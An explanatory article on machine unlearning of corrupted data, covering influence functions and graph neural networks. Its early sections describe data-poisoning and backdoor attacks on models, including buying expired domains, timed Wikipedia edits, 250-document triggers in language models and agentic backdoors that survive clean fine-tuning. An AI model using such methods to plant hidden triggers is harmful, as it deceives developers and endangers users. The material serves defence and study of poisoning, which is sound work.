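# Machine unlearning of corrupted and adversarial training data, in general and in graph neural networks

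## Corrupted training data and the idea of unlearning it

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of particular training examples from a trained model without the expense of retraining it. People developed it for two reasons. A person may want a company to delete her records and whatever its models learned from them. Or a developer may discover that some of the training data was wrong, because annotators mislabelled it or because somebody planted it to make the model misbehave. Such wrong examples are called *corrupted data*, whether the fault is in their features, their labels or, for models that learn from networks of connected items, their links.

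### Parameters, loss and gradient

Take a classifier that reads road signs. It receives a photograph as a list of pixel values $x$ and returns a probability for each type of sign. The formula that does this, $F_\theta$, contains a great many adjustable numbers, the *parameters* $\theta$. Every training photograph comes with a *label* $y$, the answer a human gave. The *loss* $\ell(F_\theta(x), y)$ is a number close to zero when the model puts nearly all its probability on the label, and large when it puts its probability elsewhere. Training searches for the parameters with the smallest total loss over all $n$ examples:

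$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(F_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so training searches for a solution in small steps. The *gradient* of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, that give how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Each step computes the gradient on a batch of examples and moves every parameter slightly in the direction opposite to its slope. Training repeats this many thousands of times.

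The sum is computed the same way whether or not $y_i$ is correct. A photograph of a stop sign labeled "speed limit" affects the parameters like any other example, and often more, since its loss tends to stay high. By the end of training, its effect is stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned, and deleting the photograph from the disk does not change them.

### Kinds of corruption

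The mildest kind is *random label errors*, such as those tired annotators make when they occasionally click the wrong button. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, note that modern networks withstand large amounts of random label noise, but a tiny amount of noise chosen by an adversary can cause specific mistakes. Roughly speaking, this is because the adversary's errors all push the model in one direction instead of many.

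*Interclass confusion* concentrates the errors on two classes. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) tests a version in which half the examples in each of two classes are given the other class's label. The paper does this to cats and dogs in one image collection and to maples and oaks in another. Annotators who misread the guidelines for telling two signs apart would accidentally produce much the same corruption. A corruption's *affected domain* is the set of inputs on which it makes the model err, in this case every image from the two classes.

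A *backdoor* is a learned rule that makes the model err whenever a chosen pattern, the *trigger*, is present. The classic demonstration is *BadNets* by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), who trained a road-sign reader to mistake stop signs for speed limits when the sign carried a small sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. The attacker puts the trigger on some training images, gives them the wrong label and mixes them in with the rest. A model can then reach a low loss by learning one rule for ordinary signs and another for signs with stickers. Since ordinary signs have no stickers, the second rule barely affects them, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. Gu and colleagues imagined a dishonest contractor who controls the whole training run, but the backdoor comes mainly from the poisoned images, and later studies let the attacker change only the data. Goel and colleagues, for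 instance, whiten 0.3% of the pixels in the bottom right of some images and relabel those images as class zero.

*Targeted poisoning* needs no trigger. The attacker arranges the training data to make the model misread one particular input, such as a photograph of one person. The affected domain may be a single image that only the attacker knows about. Some of these attacks leave the labels correct and alter only the images. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) lists these "clean-label" attacks separately. *Indiscriminate poisoning* instead aims to make the model worse at everything.

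### Why developers find out late

Developers usually test a model by measuring its accuracy on examples held back from training. This test can reveal indiscriminate damage, but it misses a backdoor because the held-back examples lack the trigger. Under Gu and colleagues' definition, an attack succeeds only if the backdoored model reaches the accuracy that the customer requires before accepting it. Interclass confusion can also go undetected if the same annotators labelled the test images, because the test then contains the same mistakes and the model scores well for repeating them.

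Developers cannot inspect every item in a collection of billions beforehand. According to Goel and colleagues, they can instead carefully check a random sample, run automatic defences, or wait for someone to report a problem. These methods usually find only a fraction of the corrupted data, and may find it well after the model is in use.

### Can outsiders really do this?

Much of the early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could get material into the training set. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues described a way to do this. Many large image collections of the time were only lists of web addresses with captions, so anyone who wanted the images had to download them afresh. When a web domain expires, whoever buys it decides what later downloaders will find there, even if the curators checked the original picture. At the time, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M,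 a collection of some 400 million captioned images.

They bought a handful of domains from each of ten such collections, served nothing harmful from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test whether such a small share matters, they replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. The attack changed the model's classification of the targeted image 60% of the time.

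Their second attack exploited the regular snapshots from which developers take Wikipedia's text. The snapshot software visits articles in a predictable order, so a vandal can make an edit just before the visit, leaving editors no time to undo it. They estimated that 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles were vulnerable, though they acknowledged that rate limits and bans would keep a real attacker well below that figure.

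A search for domains that had changed hands and now served different images found no attack, only a domain squatter showing advertisements. This is mildly reassuring about one method up to 2022. Six of the image collections have since published cryptographic hashes, which reveal any change to a file, but harmless changes also stop a file from matching its hash. In one older collection, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their originals.

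Measuring poisoned data as a share of the training set is also awkward for language models, because larger models train on more data. Earlier experiments had assumed an attacker who controls about 0.1% of the text, which for a large model means a huge number of documents. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the share hardly matters. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words), to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

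The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. The researchers measured success by the rise in *perplexity*, a score of how improbable a text is, and treated a rise of 50 as visible damage; every model size finished above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model. The training curves in Anthropic's own account of the study show that the smallest model ended up least affected in the 250-document runs.

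A backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. Larger models are trained on more clean text, but they also need fewer examples to learn something, and the two effects seem to offset each other. Souly and colleagues also suspect that a backdoor requires a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned text, since packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each of them less effective. The pattern also held in *fine-tuning*, the shorter round of training that turns a general model into an assistant. When they taught a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

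The 250-document result may not extend to other backdoors or models. Gibberish is easy to teach a model to produce, 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the study did not check whether a backdoor from pretraining (the first, long stage on general text) survives the fine-tuning that follows. Anthropic adds that the main obstacle for attackers is getting their text into the training set at all.

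A follow-up paper, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), estimated how often text that an attacker leaves in public comment sections would end up in training data. About 3.4% of crawled pages have comments, 71.9% of simulated injections survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of those got past the filters that developers use to clean their data. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13%, so getting 250 documents in would take attempts on between 100,000 and a million pages, which is feasible for a bot though tedious by hand.

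Studies differ on whether planted behaviour survives later training on clean data. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival, and found that less of it remained in larger models after clean fine-tuning. About 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and under 15% in one with 709 million. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a harmful action behind a trigger and found that it survived an entire clean fine-tuning pipeline. The surviving effect grew stronger as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and capability tests did not reveal it. One plausible reason for the difference is that ordinary fine-tuning data touches on opinions and tone all the time but almost never on an obscure trigger. However, Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the text in their main runs. When they used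 only 2,500 documents, ten times the number that was enough to make models produce gibberish, the effect was faint, though they tested this in a single run. More complicated behaviour probably does require more poisoned documents.

The poisoned share of the training data does seem to matter for damage to a model's general quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes the relative rise in perplexity on clean text as a power of the poison rate $\epsilon$, roughly $C\epsilon^a$, with an exponent that varies with the model and the length of training. An indiscriminate attacker would therefore need more poisoned data as training sets grow, while someone planting a simple backdoor apparently would not.

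### From deleting data to correcting a model

The term "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, gave three reasons to want it. The first was privacy, since the European Union's highest court had recently recognised a "right to be forgotten", under which Google had removed 171,183 links by October 2014. The second was security, since an attacker who pollutes the training data of a malware detector weakens the detector until the polluted samples' influence is removed. The third was usability. A member of their laboratory lent his laptop to a friend who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!", and he kept receiving news about the show on his phone even after he had deleted the search.

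Research on unlearning then came to focus mainly on privacy, partly because Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. The standard of success for this work became indistinguishability, meaning that nobody should be able to tell the model after unlearning from one trained without the deleted records.

Goel and colleagues argue that unlearning corrupted data needs a different standard from unlearning for privacy. When a patient withdraws her scan from a medical model, the model loses a correct example and may get a little worse, which is acceptable for the sake of her privacy. A developer who removes mislabelled scans expects the model to get better on the affected domain and no worse anywhere else. Some privacy methods push the model towards an even spread of guesses on the deleted examples, which doesn't help someone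 who wants a mislabelled cat recognised as a cat. The developer also doesn't need to erase every trace of a poisoned image from the parameters, as long as the trigger no longer works. It is worse if the model forgets every poisoned image the developer found but keeps the backdoor, which can happen when other poisoned images remain in the training data.

A developer who has found corrupted examples can leave the model alone, which is reasonable for a few random label errors but reckless for a backdoor. She can also remove the examples and retrain, but this was already slow in 2015, when Cao and Yang's malware detector took over a day to retrain and stayed vulnerable until then.

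She can instead patch the behaviour. Hu and colleagues favour checking an AI agent's actions before it takes them, since nobody can guarantee clean data. Another patch is to train the model further on clean examples, which has had mixed results. Souly and colleagues found that this weakened a backdoor slowly and at uneven rates. When Gu and colleagues retrained their model for reading American traffic signs on Swedish signs, the sticker still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. Either patch may leave the bad rule in the model's parameters, where an unanticipated input can still trigger it.

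Unlearning aims to remove the rule the model learned from the corrupted data. It uses the corrupted examples the developer has found to decide which parameters to change and how, with a small fraction of the computation needed for retraining. This requires some account of how those examples affected the parameters during training.

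## What it means for a training point to influence a model

The influence of a training example is the difference between the model trained with it and the model that the same training would have produced without it. Putting a number on this requires a *measurement* $m$, meaning any quantity that depends on the parameters, such as the loss on one test photograph. If $\theta^*(D)$ stands for the parameters that training on dataset $D$ returns, the influence of example $z$ is

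$$\text{Inf}(z) = m(\theta^*(D)) - m(\theta^*(D \setminus z))$$

where $D \setminus z$ is the dataset without $z$. This definition is *counterfactual*, since it compares the actual model with one that doesn't exist unless somebody retrains. A mislabelled stop sign may have almost no influence if a hundred similar photographs carry the same wrong label, because the model would have learned the mistake from them anyway.

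Two training runs on identical data give different models, because training starts from random parameters and goes through the examples in random order. The formula ignores this randomness. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each run as a draw from a probability distribution over models, and defines influence as the difference between the distributions with and without the example. The simplest version compares the average measurement, but this can miss a change in spread. In the paper's small curve-fitting task, removing one point moved the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. *f-INE* (2025) instead defines influence by how easily one can tell the two distributions apart.

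Measuring influence directly requires training many models. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a check of 50 training examples on a small language model. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one of those examples. This took 2,550 training runs on a dataset of only 1,024 text sequences.

### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied a shortcut from 1970s statistics to modern machine learning. They change an example's weight very slightly, work out how the best parameters change, and extrapolate to estimate the effect of deleting the example.

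Let $\ell(z, \theta)$ be the loss on example $z$, let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss over all $n$ training examples, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise it. Now give $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon\, \ell(z, \theta)$$

With $\epsilon = 0$ this is the original model. With $\epsilon = -1/n$ the extra term cancels the example's own share of the average, which amounts to removing it. All slopes are zero at a minimum, so for every $\epsilon$

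$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\, \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$$

The next step is to differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ and then set $\epsilon$ to zero. The first term changes because the parameters move. Its rate of change involves the *Hessian* $H$, the table of second derivatives of $R$, which gives how fast each slope changes as each parameter changes. The second term contributes the gradient of $z$, plus a piece that vanishes because it still contains the factor $\epsilon$. This leaves

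$$H \, \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} + \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta)$$

The right-hand side, $-H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta)$, is the *influence function*. Removing $z$ changes its weight by $-1/n$, so the estimated parameters without $z$ are $\hat\theta + \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta)$.

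The gradient tends to be large for examples that the model fits badly, which is often true of mislabelled ones. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains the parameters. If the other examples barely constrain them in some direction, the loss is nearly flat in that direction and the same gradient moves the parameters a long way.

The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. It also requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per model parameter. This is infeasible for a large network, so practical methods approximate the inverse's product with a gradient.

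### Ten numbers and their mean

Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$, fitted to ten values $x$ by minimising the average of $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. The best fit is the mean. The loss on each value has gradient $\theta - x$ and Hessian 1.

Nine of the values average 1, and the tenth is a corrupted 11, so the fitted mean is 2. Retraining without the corrupted value gives exactly 1. The corrupted value's gradient at the fitted mean is $2 - 11 = -9$, so the influence estimate is $2 - 9/10 = 1.1$, which is close to the retrained result.

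Now suppose five values are corrupted and all equal 11, while the other five average 1. The fit is 6, and exact removal again gives 1. Each corrupted value has gradient $-5$, so the estimate is $6 - 25/10 = 3.5$, which removes only half of the shift caused by the corruption.

In general, when $k$ of $n$ values are corrupted, the estimate recovers a fraction $1 - k/n$ of the resulting shift in the mean. For $n = 10$, this is 90% with one corrupted value and 50% with five. With nine, it is 10%, so the estimate only corrects the fit from 10 to 9.1.

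The error comes entirely from extrapolation, since the loss here is exactly quadratic and the fit is exactly at its minimum. As the weight of the five corrupted values gradually drops to zero, the mean falls at a rate that rises from 2.5 to 10, because the corrupted values hold it up less as they lose weight. The influence estimate assumes the initial rate throughout. A *Newton step*, which uses the curvature of only the remaining data, would give exactly 1.

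### Removing groups from a real classifier

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested the estimates on logistic regression, a simple classifier with a convex loss. On each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, mostly by choosing examples that resembled each other, and retrained the model without each group. The estimates ranked the groups almost correctly, with a rank correlation between 0.89 and 0.99 (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation), but they were usually too small.

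They also proved a rule similar to the $1 - k/n$ rule. When the removed group consists of $k$ copies of one example in a linear two-class model, the estimate is roughly the true effect times $1 - kc$, where $c$ is the share of the curvature that each copy supplies in its own direction. In the ten-number example, $c$ is $1/n$. In a model with many parameters, $c$ can be far larger if few other examples have the same features as the removed ones. This seems to be the case for a backdoor, since the trigger appears only on poisoned images. Influence estimates could therefore be well below the true effect of removing the poisoned images, even when those images are a tiny share of the data.

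*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that the standard estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. Suppose a hundred near-identical poisoned images teach the model a backdoor. Removing any one of them changes little because 99 remain, so the sum may be small, even though removing all of them would eliminate the backdoor. Koh and colleagues' good rankings are encouraging for a developer deciding which examples to inspect first, but she also needs the size of the change to correct the parameters.

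### Influence on parameters and on behaviour

The influence function gives one number per parameter. To estimate the effect on a chosen behaviour, one multiplies it by the gradient of the measurement:

$$-\nabla m(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta)$$

A training example's influence can vary greatly depending on what is measured. An image of a stop sign with a sticker, labeled "speed limit", may hardly affect the loss on ordinary signs but greatly affect the loss on signs with stickers.

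Koh and Liang trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, after deliberately removing 20 of the 24 children from the training data so that three of the four left had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was not obvious from its parameters, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child. But when Koh and Liang estimated each training point's influence on the loss for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

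Estimating behaviour this way adds a second straight-line approximation, which can be inaccurate even if the first is good. In the example with one corrupted value, the loss on a clean test value of 1 is 0.5 at the fit of 2 and 0.005 at the estimated parameter of 1.1. The formula above multiplies the slope of the test loss at the fit, 1, by the estimated parameter change, $-0.9$, and adds the result to 0.5. This predicts a loss of $-0.4$, which is impossible for a squared error. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) avoids this second approximation in most of its comparisons with retraining by applying the measurement directly to the estimated parameters.

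### Do the estimates work in deep networks?

Neural networks violate both assumptions of the derivation. Their loss has many minima instead of one, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. The Hessian may then have no usable inverse. The standard fix is *damping*, which adds a constant to the Hessian's diagonal. Koh and Liang used damping on an image classifier with about 2,600 parameters that had not fully converged, and still found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual changes in loss.

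This result did not carry over well to larger networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) first trained a small network on iris flower measurements, so that they could compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97 with *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.508 without it. Making the network wider or deeper also made the estimates worse.

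On handwritten digits, the correlation for the hardest test image fell from 0.95 in a small network to 0.24 in ResNet-50, a deep image network. The pattern was less consistent on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where several deep networks had reasonably high correlations and some had higher ones without weight decay. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15.

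Some of the disagreement comes from how the comparison was made. To find the "true" effect of removing an ImageNet photograph, Basu and colleagues deleted it and continued training for two more passes through the data. When they continued training without deleting anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. The effect of removing one photograph out of 1.2 million would be hard to detect against a change that large.

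Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement between the estimates and retraining into five parts:

- Retraining from scratch can reach a different low point from retraining that starts at the existing parameters.
- Damping penalises parameters for moving far from where they are.
- If training stopped early, any further training changes the model, whether or not an example has gone.
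- The estimate replaces a curve with a straight line, as in the ten-number example.
- Algorithms only approximate the inverse Hessian.

In their neural networks, the first three parts accounted for most of the disagreement when they deleted one example at a time. They concluded that influence functions give a fairly accurate answer to a different question, which they named the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). It is the solution of

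$$\arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\,\ell(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2$$

where $\theta^s$ are the existing parameters, $D_i$ measures how far the prediction on training example $i$ has moved from the existing model's prediction, and $\lambda$ is the amount of damping. In words, it raises the loss on $z$ while keeping all the predictions and parameters close to what they were.

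For each of five networks trained on handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training images, one at a time. The table gives the correlation between the influence estimates and the change in test loss for three ways of computing the "true" effect of a deletion.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from existing parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
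| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Twenty deletions are too few to conclude much from the differences among the low figures, but the last column is clearly different. Random deletions are also a harder test than Koh and Liang's, which included only the most influential examples. Basu and colleagues had already found that the estimates were much less accurate for training images with low influence.

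The PBRF is a reasonable target for finding mislabelled examples, and Grosse and colleagues (2023) adopted it for language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. The PBRF is less suitable for a developer who wants the model that clean training would have produced, because its first term preserves the existing predictions on all training data, including corrupted examples that nobody has found. It therefore tends to preserve the mistakes the model learned from those examples. Bae and colleagues also found that the straight-line error rose sharply as they removed more examples.

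### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has put influence functions on a firmer footing by studying the training run instead of an ideal minimum. The technique, *unrolled differentiation*, follows the effect of a small cut in an example's weight through every training step. If $r_t$ is the resulting rate of change in the parameters after $t$ steps, then

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, r_t + \frac{\eta_t}{B}\, \delta_t\, \nabla \ell(z, \theta_t)$$

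Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\eta_t$ is the step size, $H_t$ is the Hessian averaged over the current batch of $B$ examples, and $\delta_t$ is 1 if $z$ is in the batch and 0 otherwise. The first term carries forward the existing effect, which curvature shrinks where the loss is bowl-shaped, and the second adds a new contribution each time $z$ is in the batch. Near a minimum, the two balance on average when $r = \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z, \theta)$, which is the influence estimate for removal. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a connection of this kind for long training runs without assuming convexity, which may explain why influence functions can work in deep networks.

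In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) computed the exact derivative of a model's output with respect to the weights on its training data, through an entire training run. They report near-exact predictions of how the output changes when training data is removed. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) explains that the starting parameters and the order of the data must stay fixed so that the output varies only with these weights. The predictions therefore apply to one particular run. The method also requires a smooth training process, and *MathaMAGICal* found that the validity of its results depended on the training recipe.

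According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), computing the derivative for one behaviour takes about as much compute as training the model, and the derivative can then be used to predict the effect of removing any subset. This saves a lot of compute when comparing thousands of possible removals, but a developer who already knows which examples to remove could retrain with a similar amount. The predictions are also straight-line extrapolations, so they can be wrong even when the derivative is exact, as in the ten-number example, where the estimate for five corrupted values was 3.5.

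An accurate influence score may also point to examples that a human would not recognise as the cause. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, separated out the training sentences with some property, such as a reflexive pronoun like "himself". They trained small language models with and without these sentences to check that the models had learned the property from them. They then tested whether three approximate influence methods picked out the same sentences. The top-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, likewise found that raw influence scores often miss poisoned images.

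In all these estimates, removing an example deletes one term from the total loss and leaves every other term unchanged. A graph neural network computes its prediction for each item partly from the features of linked items, so removing one item also changes the loss on its neighbours.

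## How message passing spreads corruption across a graph

A *graph* is a set of items, called *nodes*, with links between them, called *edges*. In a citation network, the nodes are papers and an edge joins two papers if one cites the other. Each node has features, such as the words in the paper, and some nodes have labels, such as the paper's topic. *Node classification* is the task of predicting the missing labels.

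*Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), the model that most later work builds on. One of its test cases was Cora, a network of 2,708 papers on seven topics with 5,429 links. Training used the labels of 20 papers per topic, 140 in total, and the features and links of all the papers, including those in the test set.

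### One layer of graph convolution

A GCN is a kind of *graph neural network* (GNN), a model that computes each node's representation from its own features and those of its neighbours. It does this by *message passing*: in each layer, every node combines its neighbours' representations with its own. One GCN layer is

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2} \tilde{A} \tilde{D}^{-1/2} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right)$$

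Each row of the table $H^{(l)}$ is one node's representation after $l$ layers, and $H^{(0)}$ contains the original features. $\tilde{A}$ has a 1 wherever two nodes share a link, and along its diagonal so that every node counts as its own neighbour. $\tilde{D}$ contains the row totals of $\tilde{A}$, which are used to scale the sums so that nodes with many links don't get huge ones. Multiplying $H^{(l)}$ by these tables gives each node a weighted sum over itself and its neighbours. The layer then multiplies the result by the learned weights $W^{(l)}$ and applies $\sigma$, which sets negative numbers to zero. In the last layer, a different function turns the result into class probabilities.

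A graph neural network applies the same weights to every node. The training loss sums the errors on labelled nodes only, but each error depends on the features of nearby nodes, labelled or not.

The links contribute a lot to accuracy. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer GCN reached 79.8% accuracy, while an ordinary two-layer network that ignores the links reached 55.9%.

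### A path of five nodes

Suppose five nodes form a path, A–B–C–D–E. C holds a corrupted value of 9, and the others hold 0. In each layer, every node's value becomes the mean of its own value and its neighbours' values, with no learned weights.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| After one layer | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| After two layers | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

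B's value after one layer is $(0 + 0 + 9)/3 = 3$. A has only one neighbour, so its value after two layers is $(0 + 3)/2 = 1.5$. By then the corruption has reached all five nodes, although A and E are not directly linked to C.

Deleting C splits the path in two and leaves every remaining value at 0. B and D also now average two numbers each instead of three, which can change their results even when the deleted value is harmless. If C held 0 and B held 6, B's value after one layer would be 2 with C in the graph and 3 without it.

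In general, removing node $v$ from a graph $G$ changes the total loss from

$$\sum_{u \in V_L} \ell(F_\theta(G)_u, y_u) \quad \text{to} \quad \sum_{u \in V_L \setminus v} \ell(F_\theta(G \setminus v)_u, y_u)$$

where $V_L$ is the set of labelled nodes and $F_\theta(G)_u$ is the prediction for node $u$. The term for $v$ disappears, and the graph inside all the other terms changes too. If C has no label, there is no term to delete, but A's two-layer value still falls from 1.5 to 0, so if A has a label, the model now learns from a different example. About 95% of the nodes in Cora have no label in training.

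### Corruption in the weights and in the input graph

Corrupted data can affect a GNN's predictions in two ways. It changes the weights during training, and any corrupted node or edge left in the graph afterward also affects the averages the model takes over neighboring nodes when it makes predictions.

To see both channels in the path, add 3 to every number, so that the clean nodes hold 3 and C holds 12. The two-layer averages are then 4.5, 5, 6, 5 and 4.5. Let the model multiply each average by one learned weight $w$, and suppose the correct answer for every node is 3. Clean training would give $w = 1$. If only A and E have labels, training on the corrupted graph gives $w = 3/4.5 = 2/3$, which fits both labels perfectly. The model's prediction for A then depends on which channels the developer repairs:

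| | C still in the graph | C deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Weight from corrupted training, 2/3 | 3 | 2 |
| Weight from clean training, 1 | 4.5 | 3 |

Deleting C without changing the weight makes a correct prediction wrong, because the weight had adapted to C's presence. Correcting the weight but leaving C in place also gives a wrong prediction. A real network has many weights and won't always get worse after only one of these changes, but the developer has to consider both the learned weights and the corrupted data still in the graph.

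The same split appears in the mathematics of an attack by Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*. They calculate how the attacker's objective $\mathcal{L}$ after training responds to a small change in the graph. Writing $f$ for the predictions and $\theta$ for the trained weights, the result is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dG} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial G} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}\,\frac{d\theta}{dG}\right]$$

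The term $\partial f / \partial G$ is the effect through the input graph with the weights held fixed, and the product next to it is the effect through the weights.

Wrong features and wrong links spread corruption through both message passing and the trained weights. A wrong label spreads it only through the weights, because labels never enter the layer formula. The mislabelled node's features and links may still be correct, and deleting the node discards them. Kolipaka tested this on Cora with manipulated labels in her thesis, *Corrective Unlearning For Graph Neural Networks* (2025). Unlearning methods recovered more accuracy on the affected classes when they kept the identified nodes' links than when they cut them.

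### How far messages can travel

In a GNN with $n$ layers, message passing over the input graph from node $s$ can affect the representation of node $v$ only if $v \in \mathcal{N}^n(s)$, where $\mathcal{N}^n(s)$ is the set of nodes within $n$ hops of $s$. Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues (2025) state this as a lemma in *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* and note that it is widely known.

The proof goes layer by layer. After one layer, a node's representation depends only on itself and its immediate neighbours. After two, it also depends on its neighbours' neighbours, and each further layer adds one hop. The nodes that can affect a given node's output are its *receptive field*. On the path, C would not affect A or E in a one-layer network.

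Deleting a node can affect nodes one hop further away than changing its features can. In a GCN, the size of each message also depends on the sender's number of links. Deleting C changes B's number of links, and therefore B's message to A, even in a one-layer network. This doesn't happen with plain averages, because each node divides only by its own number of neighbours.

The lemma assumes the weights are fixed, so it does not bound the effect of corrupted training, which changes them. Suppose a sixth node, F, holds 3 and has no links, so no message from C can reach it. The model still multiplies F's value by the same weight as every other node's, so corrupted training changes F's prediction from 3 to 2. Kolipaka and colleagues use the lemma to narrow their search for affected neighbours, but they need a separate step to undo the effect of wrong labels on the weights.

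### What decides the strength of a message

Some nodes in the receptive field of a node $x$ affect its representation far more than others. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, measure how much the final representation of $x$ changes when the features of another node $y$ change slightly. For each $y$, they add up the absolute values of all the derivatives and divide by the total over all nodes to get $y$'s share of the influence on $x$. This share measures only influence through the input graph, not the influence of a training example on the weights.

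They found that these shares follow a *random walk*. A walk starting at A on the path either stays put or moves to a neighbour at each step, with equal probability for each option. The chance of moving to B and then C is $1/2 \times 1/3 = 1/6$, and one sixth of 9 is 1.5, which is A's value after two layers.

For plain averaging, it follows from arithmetic that the shares match the random walk. For a network with learned weights and the function $\sigma$, Xu and colleagues prove that they match on average if every route through the network is active with the same probability. This assumption is a strong simplification, since $\sigma$ switches routes off depending on the data. Even so, their heat maps of trained GCNs look much like the corresponding random walks.

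The random walk explains the effect of *degree*, a node's number of links. A node with one neighbour takes half its average from that neighbour, while a node with 99 neighbours takes 1% from each. A corrupted paper linked to only one other can badly distort that neighbour, and a corrupted hub can slightly distort many.

More layers spread the corruption further and more evenly. If the averaging on the path continued forever, all five nodes would settle at $27/13$, or about 2.08. How soon this happens depends on the shape of the graph. In the densely connected core of a social network, the number of steps a walk needs to spread over nearly all the nodes grows only logarithmically with the core's size. A walk that starts in a sparse, tree-like part stays local for longer, then spreads quickly if it reaches the core. GCNs often work best with only two layers, which keeps most effects of message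 passing fairly local.

Architecture also affects how corruption spreads. Residual connections carry a node's previous representation forward, so each node keeps more of its own features, as in a lazy walk that is more likely to stay where it is. Models that learn to give some neighbours more weight resemble a biased walk.

The harm messages do also depends on *homophily*, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. If most of a paper's neighbours are on its topic, averaging strengthens the evidence for that topic, and one bad neighbour has little effect. False links to papers on another topic add evidence for the wrong class. An attacker can therefore change a node's prediction without touching its features or links, by changing other nodes or links nearby.

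### Measuring the influence of nodes and edges

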